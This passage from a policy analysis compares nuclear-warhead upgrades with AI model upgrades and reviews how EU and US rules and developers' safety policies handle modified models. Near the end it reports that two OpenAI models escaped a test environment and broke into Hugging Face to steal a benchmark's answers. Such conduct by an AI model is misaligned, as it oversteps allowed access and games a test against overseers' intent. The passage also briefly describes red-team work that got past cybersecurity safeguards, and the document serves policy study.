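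They also estimate that the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy such targets rose from about 20% to 100% in a decade. Attacking each of Russia's 136 missile silos with two warheads would take 272 of the 506 W76s then deployed with the new fuze. The estimate assumes that half the warheads would land within about 100 meters of the target and that the silos can withstand a blast pressure of 10,000 pounds per square inch. For targets that can withstand only 2,000, the chance of success was already 83% with the old fuze and is 99% with the new one.

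The agency that maintains American warheads has presented the new fuze as part of keeping the stockpile in working order. British submarines use the same type of missile, and Defence Secretary Des Browne had earlier told the BBC that the new fuze was "not an upgrading of the system" and only made sure the system worked at maximum efficiency.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze Big Effect* disputes this, citing American officials. In 1997 the Department of Energy said the fuze was meant to let the W76 take advantage of the missile's accuracy. Around the same time, Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile program, wrote that changing the fuze would let the warhead meet the missile's original requirement for destroying hard targets.

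A better defense of the program than Browne's is that the United States already had about 400 larger W88 warheads, which had a similar fuze and could destroy silos. The new W76 fuze therefore gave more warheads an existing capability without giving the country a new kind of mission. On this reading, the administration kept its promise, but the promise restrained very little, because the number of warheads with a dangerous capability could grow severalfold without any of them counting as new.

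An earlier treaty, START II, would have required the United States to retire the MX, the land-based missile it relied on to destroy silos. The Navy had too few W88 warheads to take over that role, which is partly why the government decided to improve the W76.

**The B61-12, a bomb dropped from aircraft, makes up for a smaller explosion with greater accuracy.** The United States produced it between 2021 and 2024 by refurbishing older B61 bombs and fitting them with a guided tail. Its maximum explosive power is about 50 kilotons, compared with about 360 for the most powerful version it replaces.

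The distance at which a blast can destroy a given target grows with the cube root of its explosive power. The older bomb was about 7.2 times as powerful, so its destructive radius was only about 1.9 times as large. The new bomb can do as well against the same target if it lands about half as far away. Outside analysts put the typical miss at about 30 meters with the guided tail and more than 100 without it, so the new bomb's accuracy should more than make up for its smaller explosion.

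American officials argued that the B61-12 added no new capability because it could cover the same targets as the old bombs with a smaller explosion. Critics replied that the B61s in Europe had been less powerful and unguided, so the guided tail greatly improved their ability to destroy buried or hardened targets. They also worried that a president might be more willing to use a bomb that caused less fallout. As with the W76, the answer depends on whether the upgraded bomb is compared with the particular bomb it replaced or with the whole American arsenal.

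The government's weapons planners foresaw what the fuze would do. A study had calculated its effect in 1994. The Navy received the first improved W76 in February 2009, more than a year before Obama's promise. Kristensen and colleagues think policymakers outside the government, and probably some inside it, missed the importance of a change that looked minor to non-specialists.

No foreign government had negotiated the promise, so the gap was not a concession to one. But to win Senate approval of New START, Obama's administration did offer more money for maintaining and modernizing nuclear weapons. Life extension was therefore part of a domestic bargain over that treaty, though it is unclear how many of the people who accepted the bargain understood what the new fuze could do.

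### How far the comparison with AI goes

Engineers can improve an AI system without changing the model's weights, just as they can improve a nuclear weapon system without changing the explosive. SALT I did not cover additional warheads, and a rule that applied only to changes in the weights would similarly not cover a new browser tool, better scaffolding or 100 times more inference compute.

The estimate of the fuze's effect also resembles a compute-equivalent gain. Kristensen and colleagues asked how many old warheads would match one improved warhead, while Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training compute would improve a model as much as a given enhancement does. Both answers depend on the task. The fuze, for example, adds little against an ordinary building, which the old warhead would probably have destroyed.

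The history doesn't show how much a fixed set of weights limits later upgrades. Old hulls limited how much rebuilding could improve battleships, but limits on launchers did little to hold back MIRVs. For AI, the effect of fixed weights probably varies by task, as the gains from extra inference compute do.

**Copying an AI upgrade usually takes far fewer resources than copying a warhead upgrade.** American factories had to build and fit a fuze for every warhead. By the end of 2016, eight years after full production began, they had finished about 1,200 of a planned 1,600. A developer can write scaffolding once and offer it to every customer on the same day. Inference compute is a partial exception, because running a hundred copies of a model takes about a hundred times as much computing power every time. A chip shortage could slow the spread of upgrades that rely on more inference compute,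 but not of better instructions.

**AI upgrades also spread faster than these weapons upgrades did.** Four years passed between Congress first voting money to raise the American guns and the decision to alter the *Oklahoma* and the *Nevada*. In that time Britain protested, the Navy corrected its figures and Congress changed its mind. The W76's fuze was first delivered about 15 years after the 1994 study. New AI scaffolding may be in wide use within weeks, before a regulator has time to object or negotiate.

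**Far more people can upgrade AI systems.** Five governments signed the naval treaty and two signed SALT I, and each controlled the navy or missile force it agreed to limit. An AI developer does not have this control, because customers and holders of published weights can make many upgrades themselves.

A developer can undo some AI upgrades faster than a state can undo a warhead upgrade. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can disable a tool or cap inference compute for all its customers at once. Removing the new fuzes from 506 warheads would have taken the United States months or years. Once the weights are public, the developer can't impose these limits on people who run their own copies.

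The effects of AI upgrades are harder to predict, though. Naval engineers could calculate a gun's new range before altering the ship, and weapons scientists could estimate the effect of the fuze 15 years before the first delivery. Developers have no comparable formula for what new scaffolding will add to a model, and usually have to test it to find out. The people who write an AI rule may therefore know much less about the consequences of leaving out scaffolding than the SALT I negotiators knew about the consequences of leaving out warheads.

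## How do current AI laws treat a modified model?

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require developers of general-purpose models to produce documents, assess risks and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release. Whether a changed model counts as new therefore affects who has to do this work and when, but not whether anyone may sell the model. Coverage depends mainly on training compute, so further training is more likely to bring a model under these laws than better tools or scaffolding.

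### When a company modifies someone else's model

Under the EU's AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify how much change this takes. The European Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and so legally responsible for it, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical sign of such a difference is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

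Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the modifier may not know the original figure. It should then try to estimate it. If it can't, one of two fixed limits applies:

- one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk;
- one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it is any other general-purpose model.

The fixed limits can be far stricter than the main test. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, one third of that is about 1.7 × 10^26, which is 50 times the fixed limit for a model with systemic risk. So a modifier has good reason to find out the original model's training compute or produce a defensible estimate of it.

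The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under a single fixed number, the same round of fine-tuning would count as minor on a small model and major on a large one. The proportion is a sensible way to compare amounts of training, but it doesn't measure the training's effects. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had large effects but would fall far below the one-third threshold.

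The European Commission set the limit high deliberately. It says in its published FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider, and presents this as support for innovation. In its guidelines, it accepts that few modifications currently exceed one third and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. Cursor's Composer 2 is probably an exception. If a quarter of its pretraining compute came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor added about three times the compute of the original pretraining, even before reinforcement learning. That would make Cursor the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU.

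A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to do only three things: document the modification, summarize the data it added, and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the testing and reporting duties that apply to such models.

### Where the one-third test leaks

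The guidelines do not specify whether to add together the compute used in successive modifications. Three rounds of training that each take 20% of the original compute come to 60%, but no single round exceeds one third. The law firm Orrick advises companies to keep a running total anyway, because elsewhere the AI Act counts training compute cumulatively. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for changes below one third. Orrick interprets this as leaving responsibility with the original provider, even though that company didn't make the changes and the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell it about them. An exception may apply if the modifier sells the model under its own name.

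Orrick suggests that providers solve this by contract, for example by requiring customers to report their fine-tuning. That could work if customers use the model on the developer's servers. It is harder if the developer publishes the weights, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models depend on letting people modify the model freely.

An earlier draft of the guidelines covered a case that the final text does not. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over that level, but the addition is only 22% of the original, which is below the one-third threshold for a significant change. Under the draft, the second company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew, or should have known, the original figure. Under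 the final text, the Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator, or it could designate the model as posing systemic risk.

Imprecise measurement also weakens the one-third test, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. A company that estimates its modification at 30% of the original compute may have used as much as 39%, which is above the one-third threshold. New START's negotiators set their limit on changes in a missile's dimensions to match the accuracy of the inspectors' measurements. The one-third test has a much larger margin of error, and the company does the measuring itself.

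The computing power a company must count also depends on the type of model. For a model with systemic risk, the company counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data that it later discarded. This should cover most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts for each one that improves it. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that contributed directly to changing the weights, which arguably leaves out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning. The rules are most lenient toward distillation. When a company trains its own model on a frontier model's answers, the compute that trained the frontier model does not count toward the new one.

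### The original developer's upgrades

The one-third test does not apply to the company that made the model. Under the final guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterward, whether before or after release, even if the developer hires someone else to do the work. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts, describes the developer's later work as "never" producing a new model.

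The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), published in April, set out the Commission's first proposal, which would have applied a one-third test to original developers as well. The test used one third of the compute at which the rules begin to apply, rather than one third of the compute the particular model had used. A developer's modification would have created a distinct model for the systemic-risk rules if it took more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the basic rules on all general-purpose models, the limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because the draft set the threshold for those models at 10^22 FLOP. The final text raised that threshold to 10^23 FLOP.

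The draft limit would have covered many modifications. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it equals about 0.7% of the original compute, so even fine-tuning with 1% would have produced a distinct model. For larger models, the limit would have been an even smaller share of the original compute. This is a good argument against the draft, since a developer that updates its model every month might have had to prepare separate documents and a separate risk assessment each time.

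It is a weaker argument for exempting developers altogether. The Commission could have given them the same proportional test that it gave everyone else. It says it didn't because developers also compress models, merge their weights and train one on another's answers, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. That difficulty is real, but other companies use the same techniques, and the Commission still set a test for them.

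Under the lifecycle rule, whether continued pretraining creates a new model depends, oddly, on who does it. If another company continues a model's pretraining with half the original compute, it becomes the provider of a new model, but the same work by the original developer leaves it with the old model. Someone could argue that a very long continuation is a second large pretraining run, which would start a new lifecycle. The guidelines define such a run as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities, and do not specify whether it has to start from scratch.

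Counting as an old model can also give a developer more time to comply. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission's guidelines apply this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had built from an existing pretrained model. If, before August 2, OpenAI had offered EU customers a product built on the same pretraining run, a literal reading of the guidelines would give it two extra years to bring GPT-5 into line. The Soviet Union had a similar incentive when it called the SS-25 a modernized SS-13. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle how the deadline applies.

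### The reply: the duties never stop

The best argument for the lifecycle rule is that a developer gains little from calling a model an upgrade if the developer's duties continue through every upgrade. The developer has to keep the model's documentation current. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer also has to assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. A model that starts below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can become one with systemic risk later, so the developer has to keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

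The details are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation. Such changes can include further post-training, access to more tools, more inference compute and new ways of building the model into other software.

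If the company makes such a change deliberately and plans to release it, it must finish a full new risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. It must then give the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days, although it can sometimes get an extension. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. Each report describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, so the AI Office should get some warning of large upgrades.

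A test based on whether the risk has changed is much better than the one-third test, which depends on how much compute was used to make the change. Under a risk-based test, fine-tuning that taught a model to help with biological weapons would require a new assessment even if it used little compute. A large round of fine-tuning that made the model better at writing poems might not.

The code's weakness is that the company decides whether a change is material. A company that considers an upgrade minor can release it without a new assessment, and if the AI Office disagrees, it might not find out about the upgrade until later. The code also binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to show by other means that they comply with the law, and warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications.

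### What changed in the EU in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. None of the changes that the law firm Mayer Brown lists affects the one-third test or the lifecycle rule. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same approach and 10^23 threshold as the July 2025 text.

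The amendment matters more for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. It postponed the rules for these uses to December 2, 2027, and for AI used as a safety component in regulated products to August 2, 2028. A system already in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. Unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, a company with an old hiring tool could avoid the rules indefinitely by keeping each improvement small enough. The test for these systems does cover more than changes to the weights, though, since a company can change a system's design without retraining its model.

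Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model's recall. Three weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

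### California adds up the training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by following a modest pretraining run with many upgrades.

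The running total determines whether a model is a frontier model, not whether it is a new one. Once a model has passed 10^26, further training doesn't change its status. Under a separate rule, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

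SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these larger developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is large enough to need a report. This is stronger than leaving the phrase open, because each company must commit to a public test in advance, and the state can penalize a company for not following its own framework. However, a company may choose a lenient test, and two companies may choose tests that give opposite answers for the same upgrade. The United States had a related problem with the word "heavy" in SALT I, but SB 53 differs in openly letting the party with the most to gain from a loose definition write it.

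The threshold may miss more models than the drafters expected. If Sam McCandlish's compute figures for the 2026 Claude models include post-training, most of those models fall below the threshold, however capable they are.

### The eight changes under EU and California rules

The hypothetical developer's approved model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and California law treats it as a frontier model. The table shows the legal effect of each of the eight changes, assuming that another company makes only that change and knows how much compute the original model took.

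| Change | Share of original compute | EU: another company makes it | EU: the developer makes it | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | Negligible | No new provider | Same model | Report if "substantially modified" |
| Browser and code tools | None | No new provider | Same model | Report if "substantially modified" |
| Scaffolding for 100 copies | None | No new provider | Same model | Report if "substantially modified" |
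| 100 times more inference compute | None | No new provider | Same model | Report if "substantially modified" |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | No new provider | Same model | Report if "substantially modified" |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | No new provider | Same model | Report if "substantially modified" |
| Continued pretraining | 50% | **New provider** | Same model | Report if "substantially modified" |
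| New pretraining run | 100% | **New model** | **New model** | **Report required** |

If the other company did not know the original compute and could not estimate it, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Either the fine-tuning, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or the reinforcement learning would then make the company a provider. If it knew the original compute, it could do both and stay under the limit, because together they use 31% of that compute.

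The California column looks uniform because the model has already passed the threshold. A smaller model gives a different result. Suppose the original took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer adds reinforcement learning worth 30% of that:

8 × 10^25 + 2.4 × 10^25 = 1.04 × 10^26

The upgrade makes the model a frontier model under California's SB 53, so the developer has to publish a report when it releases the upgraded version. In the EU, where the model was already far above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the same training doesn't create a new model or a new provider, no matter who does it. The developer's continuing duties would still apply, and an upgrade of this size would very likely require a new risk assessment under the Code of Practice.

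SB 53 is less clear about a company that makes a small change to someone else's frontier model. The compute total includes the original training run, so a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train is still above the threshold after another company briefly fine-tunes it. Read literally, the law could make the second company a frontier developer even though it did almost no training. A narrower reading would count only the training a company did itself. The EU's one-third test settles this question, though it exempts many modifications.

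### New York, Illinois and an earlier California bill

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if the computing power for the new model cost more than $5 million. The EU's count leaves out this kind of copying. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law.

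Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also resembles California's law but adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers starting in 2028. If a company may write its own definition of a substantial modification, an outside auditor is well placed to notice when the company applies it strictly to small changes and loosely to a major one.

California had earlier considered a numerical threshold for fine-tuning. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version would have become a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A version with less fine-tuning than that would have counted as a derivative of the original, as would a copy combined with other software. The original developer would have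 kept some responsibility for derivatives.

Under SB 1047, the hypothetical developer's reinforcement learning, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have been five times the compute limit, and the 1% fine-tuning would have fallen well short of it. The limit would have been much easier to apply than the phrase "substantially modified", but it would have missed every enhancement that used little compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

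### The FRONTIER Act and the White House's arrangements

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill drafted by Representative Jay Obernolte, tries to define "substantial modification", which California's SB 53 left open. The bill borrows much of SB 53, including the running total of training compute. The threshold appears as "10✖26" in the July 22, 2026 text, which must mean 10^26. A developer would have to publish a report before or when it deployed a frontier model that was new or included a substantial modification.

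The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. A browser or a code interpreter seems to be a new feature, so the bill covers some changes that don't alter the weights.

The definition is less clear about retraining. A developer could give a model a long round of reinforcement learning and then deploy it through the same app with the same features. This would change the model, but not obviously how the developer deploys it. The bill's definition of a frontier model suggests that retraining does count, because it lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification". The first definition is also somewhat circular, since a change counts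 only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, and the developer's own framework may determine when one is necessary.

The bill leaves these problems to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue criteria. That official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, the bill would gradually cover fewer of those models unless Congress amended it.

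Some of its other provisions would cover upgrades regardless of whether they count as new models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed outside organization to assess their risk management. The organization would report at least every six months and would also examine models the company used only internally. Its reports would include a large upgrade even if the developer had classified it as minor, though perhaps months after its release.

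The federal government has its own framework for "covered frontier models" but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell what makes a model covered or whether updating a covered model starts a new review. There may be security reasons for this secrecy, but it means customers and other governments can't check whether two companies with similar upgrades get the same treatment.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is public but voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. These commitments apply to a company as a whole, so they don't depend on whether a model is new or specify which updates need a fresh assessment. The standards due in January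 would be a natural place to specify this.

### Which rules reach tools, scaffolding and inference compute

Among these texts, only the EU's Code of Practice names both tools and inference compute as possible reasons for a new assessment.

| Text | Further training | New tools | New scaffolding | More inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | Only by another company | No | No | No |
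| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if material | Yes, if material | Yes, if material | Yes, if material |
| California's SB 53 | Counts toward 10^26; report if "substantially modified" | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Counts toward the threshold; definition unclear | Yes, if a significant new feature | Probably, if offered as a new feature | Unclear |

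SB 53 refers to a modified version of a model. A developer could reasonably say that a model with unchanged weights is the same version, or that a chatbot that can suddenly run code for hours is a substantially modified product. The developer can adopt either position in its framework.

The AI Act limits the Code of Practice's safety chapter to companies that provide models, so the chapter doesn't cover those that build systems around them. Samwald and colleagues therefore have the provider consider the software that others may build around the model and the computing power they may use, as far as it can reasonably foresee them. A provider can plan for a customer who adds a browser, but it will find it much harder to plan for scaffolding that nobody has invented yet. The customer who invents that scaffolding has no duty under the code to report what it can do.

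## When do developers test an updated model again?

California's SB 53 lets each large developer define a substantial modification, and the EU's Code of Practice lets a company judge whether a change is material. When a model is tested again therefore depends largely on the developer's own safety policy, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take if a model has them. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe in words, not numbers, how large a change has to be before the company assesses a model again.

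### The wording now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last updated in July, requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model covered by its earlier published analyses. For a model used only internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either by automating research or by acting against the company's intentions in high-stakes work.

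The policy doesn't define "significantly", but its baseline is well chosen because it moves only when Anthropic publishes an analysis. If a gain of more than 5 points on a capability index counted as significant, the first of two 4-point upgrades would need no analysis. The second would be 8 points above the last analyzed model, so it would need one, and the baseline would move up only when that analysis was published. The weakness is that a few paragraphs in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model at its release, may also count as an analysis and move the baseline.

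Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, including any upgrades it considered minor. Each report describes the models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. An upgrade released just after that date could go about seven months before a report covers it.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Its examples of past releases included Operator and deep research, two agents that browse the web, so a release did not have to be a new general-purpose model to count.

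OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach one of its risk thresholds, if existing safeguards don't already address that risk. These can include a major new feature for an existing model, or an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The FRONTIER Act bill's definition of a substantial modification uses similar examples of new features. But OpenAI has to test an incremental update to learn whether its gain is unexpectedly large.

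In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises and often criticizes the companies. Google's wording is the broadest of the three, because an update can meet it without being near a danger threshold or surpassing all of Google's other models. But "material" is no more precise than "significantly".

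California may not be able to enforce all of this wording. Gallagher explains that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document in May and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

### The old triggers: effective compute and months of post-training

Developers used to set numerical triggers for retesting. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for comprehensive new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements, whichever came first. OpenAI's first framework, from that December, used a twofold increase in effective compute (OpenAI, 2023).

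Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much compute, and its new algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling both would have reached Anthropic's fourfold trigger.

This measure can distinguish models that a count of FLOP can't. If the hypothetical developer's new pretraining run used algorithms four times as efficient as the approved model's, it would have triggered new tests under Anthropic's old policy, even though both runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and continued pretraining would together have multiplied training compute by only 1.81. Unless better methods made up the difference, only the time limit would have required new tests.

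Anthropic originally combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the danger level even if effective compute grew sixfold, so that the next tests, at fourfold growth, would happen before a model reached that level. The company found that it couldn't predict capabilities well enough to establish this buffer with confidence, and in one area of risk it hadn't designed its tests to establish one.

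The three-month time limit was simple but crude. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that the extra days produced better tests. The company concluded that the limit made its teams repeat tests often instead of improving them. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. At the recent pace of progress, the best models gain about 7 points on a capability index in that time.

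In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the two numbers with regular Risk Reports and its own judgment of what is "significantly more capable." This is a loss for anyone who wants to check the company's decisions. An auditor with access to training records could have determined whether six months had passed, and could at least have argued about whether there had been a fourfold increase. It is much harder to show that Anthropic was wrong to consider a gain insignificant.

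The change may make it easier for Anthropic to answer honestly, though. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Now, if Anthropic calls a model significantly more capable, it usually only has to publish an analysis. New START could similarly use a sensitive definition of a new missile because little depended on whether a missile counted as new.

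### Three Codex releases

The system cards for OpenAI's Codex programming models show how one developer treats a series of updates. The most important question was whether each model had reached "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

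| | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| How OpenAI made it | GPT-5 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Built on an updated reasoning model and trained for very long tasks | Combines strengths of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2; no method given |
| Biology tests in the card | None; relies on GPT-5's | Five | Four |
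| Cybersecurity tests in the card | Better results, but no scores | Three, with results | Three, with results |
| Tests of AI self-improvement in the card | None | Five | Two |
| Outside testers named | None | Irregular, METR, Apollo Research | Irregular, Apollo Research, US and UK government institutes |
| Cybersecurity rating | Below High | Below High | High, as a precaution |

OpenAI released **GPT-5-Codex** about five weeks after GPT-5. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports new tests of whether the model refused harmful requests and resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages or code. For the model's most dangerous abilities, OpenAI mostly referred readers to the assessment of GPT-5, explaining that the additional training data emphasized a human-like coding style.

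That was a reasonable argument for not repeating the biology tests, since learning to write tidier code is unlikely to teach a model much about viruses. It was less convincing for cybersecurity, where OpenAI reported a "significant improvement" on two kinds of hacking test. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, found that the model remained below High, but without scores, outsiders could not tell how close it was to that level.

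OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) included some of the missing results two months later. It gives results for both models on four simulated attacks. GPT-5 completed none of them, and GPT-5-Codex completed two. The older assessment therefore no longer described what the updated model could do in this area, even though the update was mainly about programming.

OpenAI assessed **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max** much more fully. It had trained the model to continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. This technique, called compaction, let the model work through millions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The model completed all four simulated attacks that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI still rated it below High because it made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench, a test of how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications.

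The upgrade looked like a large improvement in OpenAI's tests but a slight decline in tests by the security company Irregular. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. The results may differ because only OpenAI made full use of compaction. Irregular had little time to experiment with the scaffolding that compaction requires. A retest can miss an upgrade if the testers don't use the software that goes with it.

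GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. The model matched GPT-5.2-Codex on one test, scored 90% to GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% on CVE-Bench, and completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, up from 8.

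OpenAI repeated the main capability tests on GPT-5.3-Codex but relied partly on older models to test its safeguards. People spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the software that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests, using earlier versions from GPT-5.2-Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought a newer model could change some results, but probably not significantly. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and tested safeguards with it. In about 10 hours, it found a single message that could get around them, given repeated attempts.

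Reusing earlier tests of the blocking software is a sensible way to save effort if the software works the same way whichever model it monitors. It is riskier if a more capable model can give dangerous help in a form the software doesn't detect. A retesting rule should therefore specify whether a developer must repeat the safeguard tests as well as the model tests.

### The Midas Project's complaint

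Five days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own safety framework called for. Under the framework, a model that reached High in cybersecurity needed special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

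OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the documents ambiguous.

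OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex as a separate release and gave it a higher risk rating than its predecessors. The Midas Project's complaint was about which safeguards should have followed from that rating, not whether the model was new.

OpenAI's interpretation would be easier to accept if the company had published it before the release instead of in the new model's system card. Its conclusion may have been right, but it depended on the model's long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and used substitutes. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

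The argument returned in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, saw this as clear evidence of long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident doesn't settle the February dispute, because it involved later models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. A promise to publish findings with each release would not have covered the unreleased system.

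### Gemini 3 Deep Think

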